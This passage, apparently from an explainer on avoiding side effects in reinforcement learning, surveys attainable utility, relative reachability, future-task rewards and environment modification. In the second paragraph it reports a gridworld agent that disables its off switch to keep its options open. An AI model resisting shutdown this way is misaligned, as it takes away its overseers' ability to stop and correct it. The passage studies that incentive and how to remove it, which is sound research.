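where V_r(s) is the most reward of type r that the agent could collect starting from s. If ℛ contains a reward for arranging flowers in the vase, breaking the vase lowers the value of that reward and the agent pays for it. With one reward function for each state, attainable utility becomes a version of relative reachability. In the three gridworlds, the two measures produced nearly the same behaviour.

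Because of the absolute value, the agent is also penalised for gaining options. This mattered in a fourth gridworld, where the agent could disable its off switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch when either measure counted only losses, presumably because staying on gave it more options than being switched off. When the measures also counted gains, the agent left the switch alone. But penalising gains can also discourage useful changes. For example, a robot that cleared a blocked doorway would be penalised because it could then reach new places.

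The extra reward functions in ℛ don't have to be designed for a specific environment. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested the idea in SafeLife, a game with large, randomly generated levels. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. They used a single extra reward function from an autoencoder that compressed the agent's view of the board into one number. The agent still completed its tasks and avoided many side effects.

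This result is encouraging for learned representations, since one number can't describe everything on the board. A single number probably works when damage also reduces the agent's ability to control it. In the room with the mug, an autoencoder's single number might well track the brightness of the image, which depends mostly on the lamp. The robot could change the brightness just as easily with the vase broken, so breaking the vase would carry no penalty.

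In *Avoiding Side Effects by Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give the agent an extra reward for remaining able to complete a task it might get later. If each possible task is to reach a randomly chosen state of the room, breaking the vase makes half of the tasks impossible, just as it does under relative reachability. On its own, this reward would again encourage the agent to take the diner's sushi, in case a later task required it. They therefore count only the future tasks that would still be possible if the agent followed a default policy, such as doing nothing. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere. In gridworlds, it avoided side effects better than a penalty on irreversible actions.

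Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) reached a similar rule by assuming that the agent will learn its true objective only later. Until then, it does best to balance its current reward against its ability to pursue a range of objectives. This justifies preserving options without relying on a particular baseline. But an agent can protect its ability to complete future tasks only if its model represents what those tasks require. If its model doesn't include a vase, for example, the agent won't consider the task of putting flowers in it.

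### Changing the room instead

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar study agents whose models lack the features that their actions affect. If a robot's state doesn't include a vase, for example, the robot can't distinguish a trip that broke the vase from a trip through an empty room. People can report the damage afterwards, but the robot would then avoid the whole route, even on days when the vase is somewhere else. To learn to avoid only the vase, it would first need a state description that includes it.

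They also suggest that the user modify the environment. If the user puts the vase in a cupboard, the robot can take the fastest route without doing damage, and it needs neither a penalty nor any representation of the vase. If the robot makes the trip every day, the time saved soon outweighs the user's effort.

This solution relies on the user knowing more about the room than the robot does. The user has to notice that the vase is at risk, perhaps by watching the robot work or after it has broken another vase. Some things also can't be put away, such as the paint on the walls, and the user might want the vase on display.
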